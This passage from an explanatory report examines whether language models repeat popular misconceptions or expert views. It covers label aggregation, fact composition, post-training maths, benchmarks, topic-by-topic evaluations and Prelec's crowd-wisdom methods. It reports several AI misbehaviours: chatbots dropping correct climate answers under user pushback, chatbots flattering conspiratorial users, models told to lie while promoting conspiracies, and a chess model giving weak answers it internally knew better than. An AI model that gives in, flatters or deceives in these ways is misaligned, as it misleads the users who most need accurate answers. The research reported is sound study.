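The researchers used the individual labels from four existing datasets. For each one they combined the people who agreed most and least with the reference answers, which exaggerates the range of reliability in an ordinary crowd. They then compared their method with plain training on all the labels, with training on the majority's label, and with the 1979 Dawid–Skene method for estimating each person's errors. These are the results for their 250-million-parameter model:

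| Task | All labels | Majority's label | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

On two of the four tasks, taking a majority vote before training gave worse results than keeping all the labels. The choice of method hardly mattered on the Reddit comments, which trained people of similar reliability had labeled.

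One of their simulations closely resembles the battery thread. It used questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time, so about 37% of the labels were correct. A 780-million-parameter model with plain training answered 26% of the test questions correctly. With *REALM*, it answered 76% correctly, close to the 78% it reached when trained on the correct answers.

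The labels alone can't explain that success, because they gave the wrong answers more support. The model had probably learned enough about the physical world beforehand to agree more often with the reliable annotator. If so, the method could help a model that already tends to agree with the minority but harm one that has learned the misconception.

Chess again shows most clearly how a sign of competence can change a model's answers. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a successor to the Maia programs that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected over a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. In these positions, it chose the best move 14% of the time when given a rating below 1200, and 89% at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

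The model represented the position about equally well at every rating. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy at each level. When the researchers retrained only the layer that turns this activity into a move, the model found the best move in 83% of positions of the same kind, even at the lowest rating. The retraining used the best moves as targets, so it taught the model something, but a single layer could hardly have supplied all that chess knowledge. A model can therefore give a weak answer even when its internal activity contains the information needed for a strong one.

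Forum posts seldom carry a marker of skill as clear as a chess rating. When forum users follow each other's opinions, they also repeat the same claims, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. When that happens, the model goes back to following the majority opinion.

### Combining separate pieces of knowledge

Suppose one post mentions that a certain phone has a lithium-ion battery, and a post elsewhere explains that draining lithium-ion cells wears them out. A model that has learned both facts could advise the phone's owner not to drain it, even if everyone in the threads about that phone says the opposite. The model can reach this advice even if it was a minority answer to the owner's question, or if nobody gave it.

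Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that link two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a film received. In the test questions, one simulated expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, but no expert knew both. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the individual facts, and also on 80,000 linked questions that one expert could answer alone, to teach it how such questions work.

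| Training or answering method | Linked questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Simple guessing from common answers | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts also rephrased in several styles | 37% |
| Model names the linking entity before answering | over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to connect them. Adding more examples of linked questions steadily raised accuracy. Rephrasing the single facts also helped slightly, but rephrasing the linked questions had no effect.

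Abreu and colleagues argue that a model biased toward simple solutions should learn to connect facts once this takes less storage than memorising every linked example. That happens when the number of linked examples exceeds the number of single facts plus some fixed overhead. Their 80,000 linked examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, yet the model still failed on most new combinations. Either the overhead is large or real training doesn't follow this bias closely.

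Recent experiments suggest that language models in general have difficulty connecting facts without writing out the steps. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on linked questions whose middle entity had not appeared in any linked training example. A standard model answered almost none correctly. Abreu and colleagues didn't exclude middle entities that had appeared in linked training examples, which may be one reason their model did better. Zhang and Chen also designed three models that pass the middle entity through the network a second time. Two of them were almost perfect when trained only to predict the answer, but with ordinary training on every token, their accuracy rose and then declined.

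Results are similar for models trained on natural text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to find a person's birth year through a link to another person. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training on public text, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

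*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested much stronger models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on real facts from Wikidata, a public database, with their written reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions that link two facts, although they had learned every fact involved, and at most 12% of those that link four. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models linked up to three at least 94% of the time. The weakness is therefore mainly in retrieving facts from memory and connecting them at the same time.

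Writing out the steps may help partly because it lets a model retrieve one fact before looking for the next. A model that recalls 63% of its stored obscure facts without reasoning, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Calderon and colleagues' tests, would recall both of two independent ones only about 40% of the time. Abreu and colleagues note that naming the entity that links the two facts turns the task into selection, since some source has the answer to each step.

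A model is most likely to work out the minority's answer to the battery question when it reasons in writing or has the relevant facts in its prompt. Unless the prompt supplies the facts, the model must have learned them in training. Manuals and chemistry texts may supply facts that the forum's experts posted too rarely for the model to remember. But if it recalls only that people should drain phone batteries, careful reasoning will lead it to the majority's advice.

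## What assistants answer where the public and experts disagree

Most people use a language model as an assistant, after post-training has changed the probabilities it learned from text. If a base model gives an answer 38% of the time, the assistant may give it always or never. The result depends on who wrote the worked examples, who rated the replies and who supplied the answer key.

### How post-training selects an answer

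Training on worked examples makes a model more likely to give the answers in them, much as pretraining does with the answers in its text. If battery engineers write the examples about batteries, the assistant will tend to give the engineers' answers. But few examples deal with any one question, so the kind of author they seem to come from probably matters more than the facts in them. That would explain why Alpaca became more truthful on unrelated questions after Joshi and colleagues trained it on correct answers.

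Preference ratings work differently. Raters compare two replies, A and B, and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score, r, that predicts these choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 62% of raters prefer the reply that answers yes to the battery question. The best-fitting reward model scores "yes" higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. The score doesn't reflect who the other 38% were, so an engineer's rating counts the same as anyone else's.

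Next, the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the assistant can do is

new odds of "no" = old odds of "no" × e^((r_no − r_yes)/β)

The table starts from the forum's proportions and compares ordinary raters with a panel of engineers, 90% of whom prefer "no".

| Penalty for change (β) | Probability of "no", 62% of raters prefer "yes" | Probability of "no", 90% of raters prefer "no" |
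|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 27% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

Preference training, unlike likelihood training, can turn the view of a modest majority of raters into the answer a model gives almost every time. It does the same with the majority view of an expert panel. Real raters often have guidelines and time to look things up, so their majority view may be better informed than a forum's.

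Raters can also favour the common answer without having any opinion about batteries. People tend to like what is familiar, including popular claims in their usual wording. If this preference adds α times the logarithm of a reply's original probability to its reward, training raises the original odds to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that power is 6, and the probability of "no" falls from 38% to 5%, as it would at a temperature of one sixth. This calculation assumes that raters reward familiar content. If they reward only familiar phrasing, an expert's answer in plain words would be at no disadvantage.

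When answers can be checked, a program compares the model's final answer with a key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the probability that the model gives the key's answer, so training pushes that probability toward 1, even if most forum posts disagree with the key. The program can reward the right answer only if the model sometimes produces it. A model with a 38% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt will produce it at least once in eight attempts 98% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, that drops to 0.8%. Developers use this method mostly for mathematics and code, where keys are easy to make, whereas an engineer would have to supply the key for questions about batteries.

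Post-trained models' answers also vary less than those of the people they imitate. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which compares simulated answers with 6,075 real ones from company finance chiefs, describes a collapse toward the most common opinions that persists even when researchers assign the model a demographic profile. The ratio of simulated to real disagreement was 0.26 for executives answering the survey for the first time and 0.90 for a group about whom the model had more past data. Context can therefore restore much of the variety that is missing when a model is given only the question.

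### Why accuracy scores reward a confident guess

An assistant could avoid the choice by telling the user that opinion is split, but most tests of language models give no credit for this. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer right or wrong and count an expression of uncertainty as wrong. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so a model that guesses has an advantage at every step.

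Suppose an assistant assigns a 62% probability to "yes" being the right answer about the battery, and a right answer earns one point. The table gives the expected score for each reply.

| Reply | No penalty for errors | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| "No" | 0.38 | −0.24 | −1.48 |
| Opinion is split | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses L points, stating an answer raises the expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a one-point penalty, the threshold is 50%, so the assistant still scores best by repeating the majority's mistake. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%, and the assistant scores better by reporting the split.

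Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is worthwhile. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini with such instructions.

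They also tested four stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Scores improved at every penalty when the model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined if they disagreed.

This safeguard works better against scattered errors, which rarely repeat, than against shared ones. If an assistant answers yes to the battery question 62% of the time, two attempts agree 53% of the time, and the answer they agree on is wrong in 73% of those cases. The check would therefore increase the popular mistake's share of the answers users see. Penalties have a related limit, because they discourage only low-confidence answers. An assistant with 95% confidence that people should drain phone batteries will still give that answer under a three-point penalty.

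### The rise and decline of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, was the first large-scale test of popular misconceptions in language models. It contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. According to *HalluLens* (2025), most of the questions concern false beliefs that are common among people and therefore frequent in training text. One question, for example, is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and many people would wrongly say they get arthritis.

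Each question comes with several acceptable answers and several false ones. To grade free-form replies, Lin and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3, one to judge whether a reply was true and the other to judge whether it was informative. They needed both because a model that always declined to comment would never say anything false.

The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones. We would expect this if larger models were better at predicting popular text, including its mistakes. The choice of questions exaggerated the problem for the largest GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that it consistently answered correctly. But other model families, which were not used to select the questions, also became less truthful with size.

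That trend did not last. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, the smallest base model gave true and informative answers to about 33% of the questions, and the largest to about 50%. Post-training raised the largest model's score to about 64%, and ChatGPT scored about 78%. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because base models improved with size without it. Larger models may have learned more of the corrections that people publish alongside popular myths.

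Assistants may also have learned the answers to TruthfulQA during training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that the benchmark's questions have leaked into training data. Developers try to filter out leaked questions, but paraphrases and translations can easily get through. The same paper cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks after training on reworded versions of them.

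According to *DISCO* (2025), the benchmark's creators have corrected typos and removed outdated questions. They now recommend a version with 791 questions, each offering a choice between the best right answer and the best wrong one. Guessing scores 50% on this version, so its results aren't comparable with the free-form scores from 2021.

A high score on TruthfulQA no longer shows that a model tends to choose true answers over popular ones, since it may have memorised the answers or learned well-known corrections. A low score would still be a bad sign. The test also remains useful for comparing methods, such as scoring by a ratio of likelihoods, on the same model, because any leaked answers affect both methods.

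### Climate and medicine

UNESCO and University College London ran the largest recent test on climate, covering up to 33 models in 13 languages. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Popular confusion about the climate has evidently not stopped them from learning the textbook answers. The test had no comparison group of ordinary people, so it measures agreement with experts but not how far the models depart from public opinion.

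The same models did worse when the answer was less likely to be written down somewhere. Even the strongest correctly judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim only 71% to 77% of the time. In another task, the models had to judge whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They averaged 33.8%, about what guessing would give. The correct answers came from En-ROADS, a climate simulator, so a model could not just repeat a familiar sentence (EconoTimes, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*, 2026). Neither result implies that models follow the public, since there may be no popular view on how two climate policies interact.

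The researchers then disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About four in five of these changes came after the first objection. Some models' final answers included false claims, for example that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

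People who hold a misconception are the most likely to object when an assistant contradicts it. An assistant that gives in to objections can therefore score 90% on a test and do much worse with the users who most need the correction. UNESCO attributes the problem to training that rewards agreement with users. Raters who like being told they are right would reward such agreement.

Some models adapt their answers to a user's apparent beliefs before the user objects to anything. During the COP30 climate conference in 2025, the campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots about climate while posing as users with either conventional or conspiratorial beliefs. According to its account in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots' behaviour ranged from continuing to give scientific answers to encouraging the user to follow climate deniers. Grok made false claims to the user who appeared to distrust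 science, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025).

Medical evidence is less favourable and harder to interpret. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". But an answer can be dangerous because it leaves out a warning or invents a dose, and neither mistake comes from popular opinion. A study would have to count how many of the bad answers repeated a common myth before attributing them to the public's beliefs.

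The evidence on vaccines is mostly impressionistic. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather writes in The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines* that even Grok gives accurate answers with surprising consistency about vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food, which divide Americans along ideological lines. He bases this on exchanges he has seen on X, where users often consult Grok during arguments.

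### Economics

Economics has a better measure of expert opinion, because the Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models and compared each reply with the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

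| Model | Same answer as most common expert answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 8.4 |

The economists' own average confidence was 5.8. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest match of all 15 models, at 64.6%.

These figures understate agreement in one respect. Economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models almost never did, so the models could rarely match the experts on statements where that was the most common answer. If answers one step away also count as matches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches the experts on 96.6% of statements and Grok 4.1 on 78.0%. This measure is generous, since someone who always answered "uncertain" would match whenever the economists' most common answer was "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain".

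The models chose "agree" 59.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for individual economists. Some of this gap, which Gürdal and Torul treat as a distortion, would appear even if the models imitated the panel perfectly. If 40% of economists agreed with each statement and the rest were spread over the other answers, a model that always gave the most common answer would agree every time. Gürdal and Torul ran the models at a temperature of zero, which favours this behaviour.

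Models matched the experts less often on statements where the experts disagreed among themselves. Match rates also fell after 2019, but controlling for disagreement and uncertainty on the panel removes about three quarters of that decline. Gürdal and Torul conclude that how well models do depends on whether their training text contains a clear professional view. Some models may also depend on having seen the debate itself, since Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose abruptly for statements published after its training data ended, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

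Economists' views on big policy issues are often radically different from the public's, according to Economics Observatory. In 2013, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the Chicago panel with a representative sample of Americans and found that the share who agreed with a statement differed by about 35 percentage points on average. A model that followed public opinion would therefore often contradict the panel.

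Gürdal and Torul told every model that it was an expert academic economist. Their results show how well models can represent economists when asked to, but a user who simply asks whether rent control helps tenants may get a different answer. They also had no comparison group from the public, so they could not tell which statements the public and the economists disagree on.

Researchers need to choose such statements carefully. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) uses three economic misconceptions: that the government should balance its budget as a household does, that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one less for a citizen. Evidence can settle the rent control and immigration claims because they are about what happens. The budget claim is about what the government should do, so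 economists who agree on how deficits work can still disagree about it.

### Conspiracy theories and news

Conspiracy theories are minority views in most populations, so a model that followed the majority would reject many of them. They still test whether an assistant can resist a belief its user holds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which the researchers had told to argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

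Later work suggests that most of this effect came from the instruction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told models to argue either for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants rated a model as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo increases in belief.

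Models evidently have enough information about these theories to argue either side, so post-training and the prompt determine which side a user hears. When Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate information, arguments for the theories became much less persuasive. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, even when told to. Users don't ordinarily tell an assistant to promote a theory, but a user who wants support for one can make a similar request.

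Assistants are weaker on recent rumours, where there is no settled expert view for them to learn. The rating company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, The Decoder reports. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which draws on sites that include deliberate disinformation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases after it had published a correction.

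These errors match popular belief, but the models may not have learned them in training. If a search returns six pages with the same rumour, the prompt then contains the majority view, and a model that has learned to rely on its search results will repeat it. Better pretraining would do little to prevent this.

### Do chatbots pull people toward expert opinion?

Several writers argue that assistants push public opinion toward expert views, contrary to the worry about forums. Hausfather argues that on scientific topics, pretraining, post-training and the sources an assistant looks up all usually lead to the mainstream view. A climate sceptic can choose from many pages in a web search, but an assistant gives one answer, and users have to work to make it cast doubt on well-established science.

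AI companies also have a commercial incentive to provide accurate answers. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, notes that they build for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need accuracy, while social media companies earn money from attention. A company may also face legal liability if its chatbot gives harmful advice.

The best-known evidence is the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. In the analysis, every chatbot tested moved people away from extreme positions and toward moderate views closer to those of experts. Grok moved them toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the centre-left. The pattern held even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics.

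According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, each chatbot talked with simulated users about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Half the users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on real respondents' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch also used polling data to match personas with the chatbots that people of each party prefer.

In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch's analysis did not measure any person's opinion after a conversation. Burn-Murdoch instead calculated each user's new position as 80% of the original position and 20% of the chatbot's. On a scale from 0 to 10, a reply at 5 would move a user at 9 to 8.2 and a user at 1 to 1.8. Any reply near the middle moves users at both extremes toward the centre, and the assumed weight determines how far. Rosen-Birch adds that the study cited for the weight tested chatbots instructed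 to persuade people, unlike ordinary assistants.

The chatbots' moderate positions are a real finding, but they don't show expertise, because a model that always gave the average American's opinion would also pull both extremes toward the middle. The shifts to the left and right suggest that the chatbots do something other than repeat the average. To show that they follow experts, an analysis would have to focus on topics where experts disagree with the political centre.

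To learn the expert view from an assistant, people must also believe its answers. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check climate claims, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible. Sceptics may therefore discount the assistant's answers or, as the UNESCO test suggests, argue until it agrees with them.

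Chatbots also tend to favor existing policies, which works against new expert advice. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović put policy dilemmas to six chatbots, and ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the results. One dilemma was whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. The researchers presented each dilemma both as a new proposal and as an existing policy that the user might repeal. The chatbots recommended adopting new policies about 34% of the time and keeping existing ones about 70% of the time.

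Popular opinion about turbines and birds can't explain this, since the trade-off was identical in both versions. It looks more like a preference for leaving things alone, which many people share. Such a preference would favour outdated advice over a recent correction from experts, regardless of what most people thought of either. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so asking another chatbot would seldom help. However, the same study found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or in advice on home heating.

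### Published consensus and unpopular experts

Likelihood training can favour expert opinion because it depends on how often a view appears in the text, not on how many people hold it. Suppose 60% of the public believes a myth about the climate, but 70% of the web pages on the subject come from scientific bodies, encyclopaedias and newspapers that reject it. A model that always gives the most common answer in its training text will give the experts' answer. It does not need to recognise expertise, because experts and people reporting their views wrote most of the text.

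*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models usually give mainstream answers about science because mainstream science dominates the internet on technical subjects. It also argues that models lack the years of contact with colleagues that teach scientists which contributions to ignore. If this is right, models should do worst on subjects that enthusiasts write about constantly but specialists rarely cover.

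Most of the evidence above concerns questions with a published expert consensus that is easy to find, such as climate science, debunked conspiracy theories and statements on which economists agree. Assistants' success on these questions is useful to the public and refutes the claim that they simply repeat what most people believe. But it doesn't show what an assistant will say when only a small group of specialists knows the right answer and most of the text is wrong, as on the battery forum.

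Stomach ulcers would make a good test. Suppose a model were trained only on text from before the 1980s, which would include thousands of pages blaming ulcers on stress and acid, and perhaps a few reports of bacteria in the stomach. If the model answered that bacteria were a likely cause, it would have reached the same conclusion as Marshall and Warren. An answer that blamed stress would repeat expert consensus, popular belief and most of the training text. Developers could build similar tests from other questions that evidence later settled, as long as the training data included no later text.

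To test this on current models, a researcher would need to choose questions that later evidence or a direct check can settle, survey both the public and specialists, and count the answers in a training corpus. The researcher should also question the assistant without telling it to act as an expert. Existing studies include parts of this design. Pan and colleagues counted the pages that support rival answers but didn't compare experts with the public. *Generics in science communication* (2026) asked laypeople, scientists and models about the same scientific claims, but the questions were about how broadly each claim applied and how credible it seemed, which are matters of interpretation.

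It is also hard to distinguish an assistant's own answer from its estimate of what most people think. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether most people would. The models usually gave the same answer to both questions. That is often reasonable for common sense, because most people are right about it. But on a question like the battery one, an assistant that had learned the engineers' view and recognised it as unpopular would disagree with the popular advice while predicting that most people would accept it.

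## Finding an expert minority by asking people to predict others

A battery engineer who tells a forum not to drain phone batteries usually knows that most people there will say the opposite. Those people may not know that a better-informed group disagrees with them. A vote count doesn't show this difference, but a researcher can find it by also asking each person what share of the others will give each answer. These replies are called second-order predictions.

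Drazen Prelec of MIT developed the best-known methods that use people's predictions of others' answers. Much of the earlier work treated people's mistakes as random noise, like errors in a physical measurement. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec argues instead that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups, and that people, unlike particles, can reflect on what they know.

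### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's first method, published in 2004, rewards people for honest answers that nobody can check. He and two colleagues later used it to ask psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts the percentage of people who will give each possible answer. The score has two parts. The first depends on the respondent's own answer:

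information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

One finds the geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and exponentiating the result. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. If 40% of respondents say no and the geometric mean of the predictions is 26%, everyone who says no gets a score of ln(0.40/0.26), or about 0.43.

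The second part rewards accurate predictions:

prediction score = Σ xᵢ ln(yᵢ / xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the actual share of answer i and yᵢ is the share the respondent predicted. The prediction score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Respondents do best by predicting the shares they expect, just as a language model has the lowest loss when it matches the forum's proportions. If the two parts of the score have equal weight, all the respondents' scores add up to zero.

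Honest answers tend to earn the higher information score because people's opinions affect what they expect of others. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half agreed, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too. Those who refused predicted that 30% would agree. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but it needn't be a mistake, since a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population.

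People also don't have to think that they are in the majority. A customer who dislikes a highly rated product may still believe that most buyers are satisfied, as Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) point out in *Peer Truth Serum*. Disliking the product only has to raise the customer's estimate of how many buyers are dissatisfied.

As an example of how this rewards honesty, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes to the battery question if yes were the right answer, and 60% would if no were. People think the two answers are equally likely to be right before they consider their own evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person whose evidence favours yes gives yes a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, and predicts that 78% of people will say yes. A person whose evidence favours no gives no a probability of 80% and predicts that 66% will say yes.

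The table shows the information score each person can expect if everyone else is honest and the group is large.

| Person's real opinion | Expected score for answering "yes" | Expected score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Both people do better by telling the truth, because each expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction. The person who favours "no" expects 34% of people to say "no", but knows that those who favour "yes" predict only 22%, so the average prediction should be below 34%. The person who favours "yes" expects a smaller margin for "yes".

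Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest, though someone might if others lie. The argument also assumes that people start from the same beliefs and that any two people with the same opinion make the same prediction. Faltings and colleagues know of no scenario in which the second assumption is reasonable. Their own method asks for no predictions and allows people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. It pays people based on how their answers compare with another person's and with a published tally.

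### The surprisingly popular method

A truth serum rewards sincere answers, even mistaken ones such as that phone batteries need draining. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the right answer. Their surprisingly popular method selects the answer that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

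The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know only that it is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. In the experiment, those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

Suppose 80% of people vote yes and predict, on average, that 96% will vote yes, while the 20% who vote no predict that 76% will. The overall average prediction for "yes" is then 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 76%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Because "no" actually gets 20% of the vote, more than predicted, the method selects it. When people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than predicted, so the method selected the majority's answer, which was correct.

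In this example, the people who know the answer predict more support for it than the others do (24% compared with 4%), though they still expect to be outvoted. Prelec and colleagues found the same relationship in three studies of state capitals. People who judged a statement true predicted that 73% of respondents would judge it true, while those who judged it false predicted 49%.

### Why the right answer should beat its prediction

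The proof for questions with two possible answers has two steps. The first compares the votes an answer would get if it were right with those it would get if it were wrong:

share if right / share if wrong = odds of being right, given a vote for it / odds before anyone votes

People who vote for an answer consider it more probable than people who don't, so the ratio is above one. In the truth serum example, the odds that "no" is right start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1 for a person who votes no. "No" should therefore get four times as many votes if it is right as if it is wrong, and it does, with 40% of the vote if it is right and 10% if it is wrong.

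In the second step, each respondent, unsure which case is real, averages the two shares. If c is the respondent's probability that "no" is right, the prediction is

predicted share of "no" = c × 40% + (1 − c) × 10%

A person's prediction of the share answering "no" can't exceed 40%, and it is below 40% unless that person is certain "no" is right. If "no" is right, its actual share is 40%, so the average prediction must be too low. The same reasoning applies to "yes" if "yes" is right.

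In the report's worked example, 38% of the 1,000 posts correctly said no. To apply the proof, we also need the share that would have said no if draining batteries really were good advice. Experts would then correctly say yes 90% of the time. If laypeople repeat the advice regardless, 75% of them would still say yes. The share of "no" would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 22%, so ideal predictions would all lie between 22% and 38%.

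Real people are unlikely to be so precise. Suppose each post comes from a different person, and experts predict, on average, that 38% of people will say no, while laypeople predict 20%. The average prediction is 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 20%, or 23.6%. The actual share, 38%, is higher, so the method selects "no", although 62% said yes.

Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and stated confidence are not enough to find an expert minority by constructing two questions that produce identical votes and confidence but have different right answers. The questions use the names of the two cities, but the numbers are theoretical.

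| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only people's predictions of others' answers distinguish the two cases. McCoy and Prelec explain that an answer deserves less weight if it would have been popular whether or not it was right. If 80% of people would have voted for an answer had it been right, a 60% vote for it may even be evidence against it.

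With more than two possible answers, several can beat their predictions at once, so the method needs another calculation. For each answer k, Prelec and colleagues compute

votes for k × Σ (share that voters for k predict for i / share that voters for i predict for k)

where the sum runs over all answers i, including k itself. Applied to the illustrative Philadelphia numbers, this gives "no" 0.2 × (1 + 76/4), or 4, and "yes" 0.8 × (1 + 4/76), or 0.84. The calculation is reliable only if the people who vote for an answer consider it more probable than the other voters do.

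### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires an infinite number of respondents, some of whom vote for the wrong answer. All respondents must apply Bayes' rule correctly and vote for the answer they find more probable. They must also know how people would vote if each answer were right, without knowing which one is. Finally, once the right answer is fixed, each person's evidence must be independent of everyone else's.

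Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Suppose people predict only the vote they would expect if their own answer were right. Those with the right answer then predict the vote correctly, and the others underestimate support for the right answer, so it still wins. People who find the prediction too hard may say 50%. This pushes the result toward the majority's answer, and if everyone does it, the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. In the worked example, "no" still wins as long as at most about 54% of experts and laypeople do this.

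The theorem also guarantees only the answer that best fits the evidence people have. Before Marshall and Warren's work, the best-supported answer to what causes ulcers might well have been stress. Prelec and colleagues suggest stating this limit in the question, for example by asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence".

### Results with people

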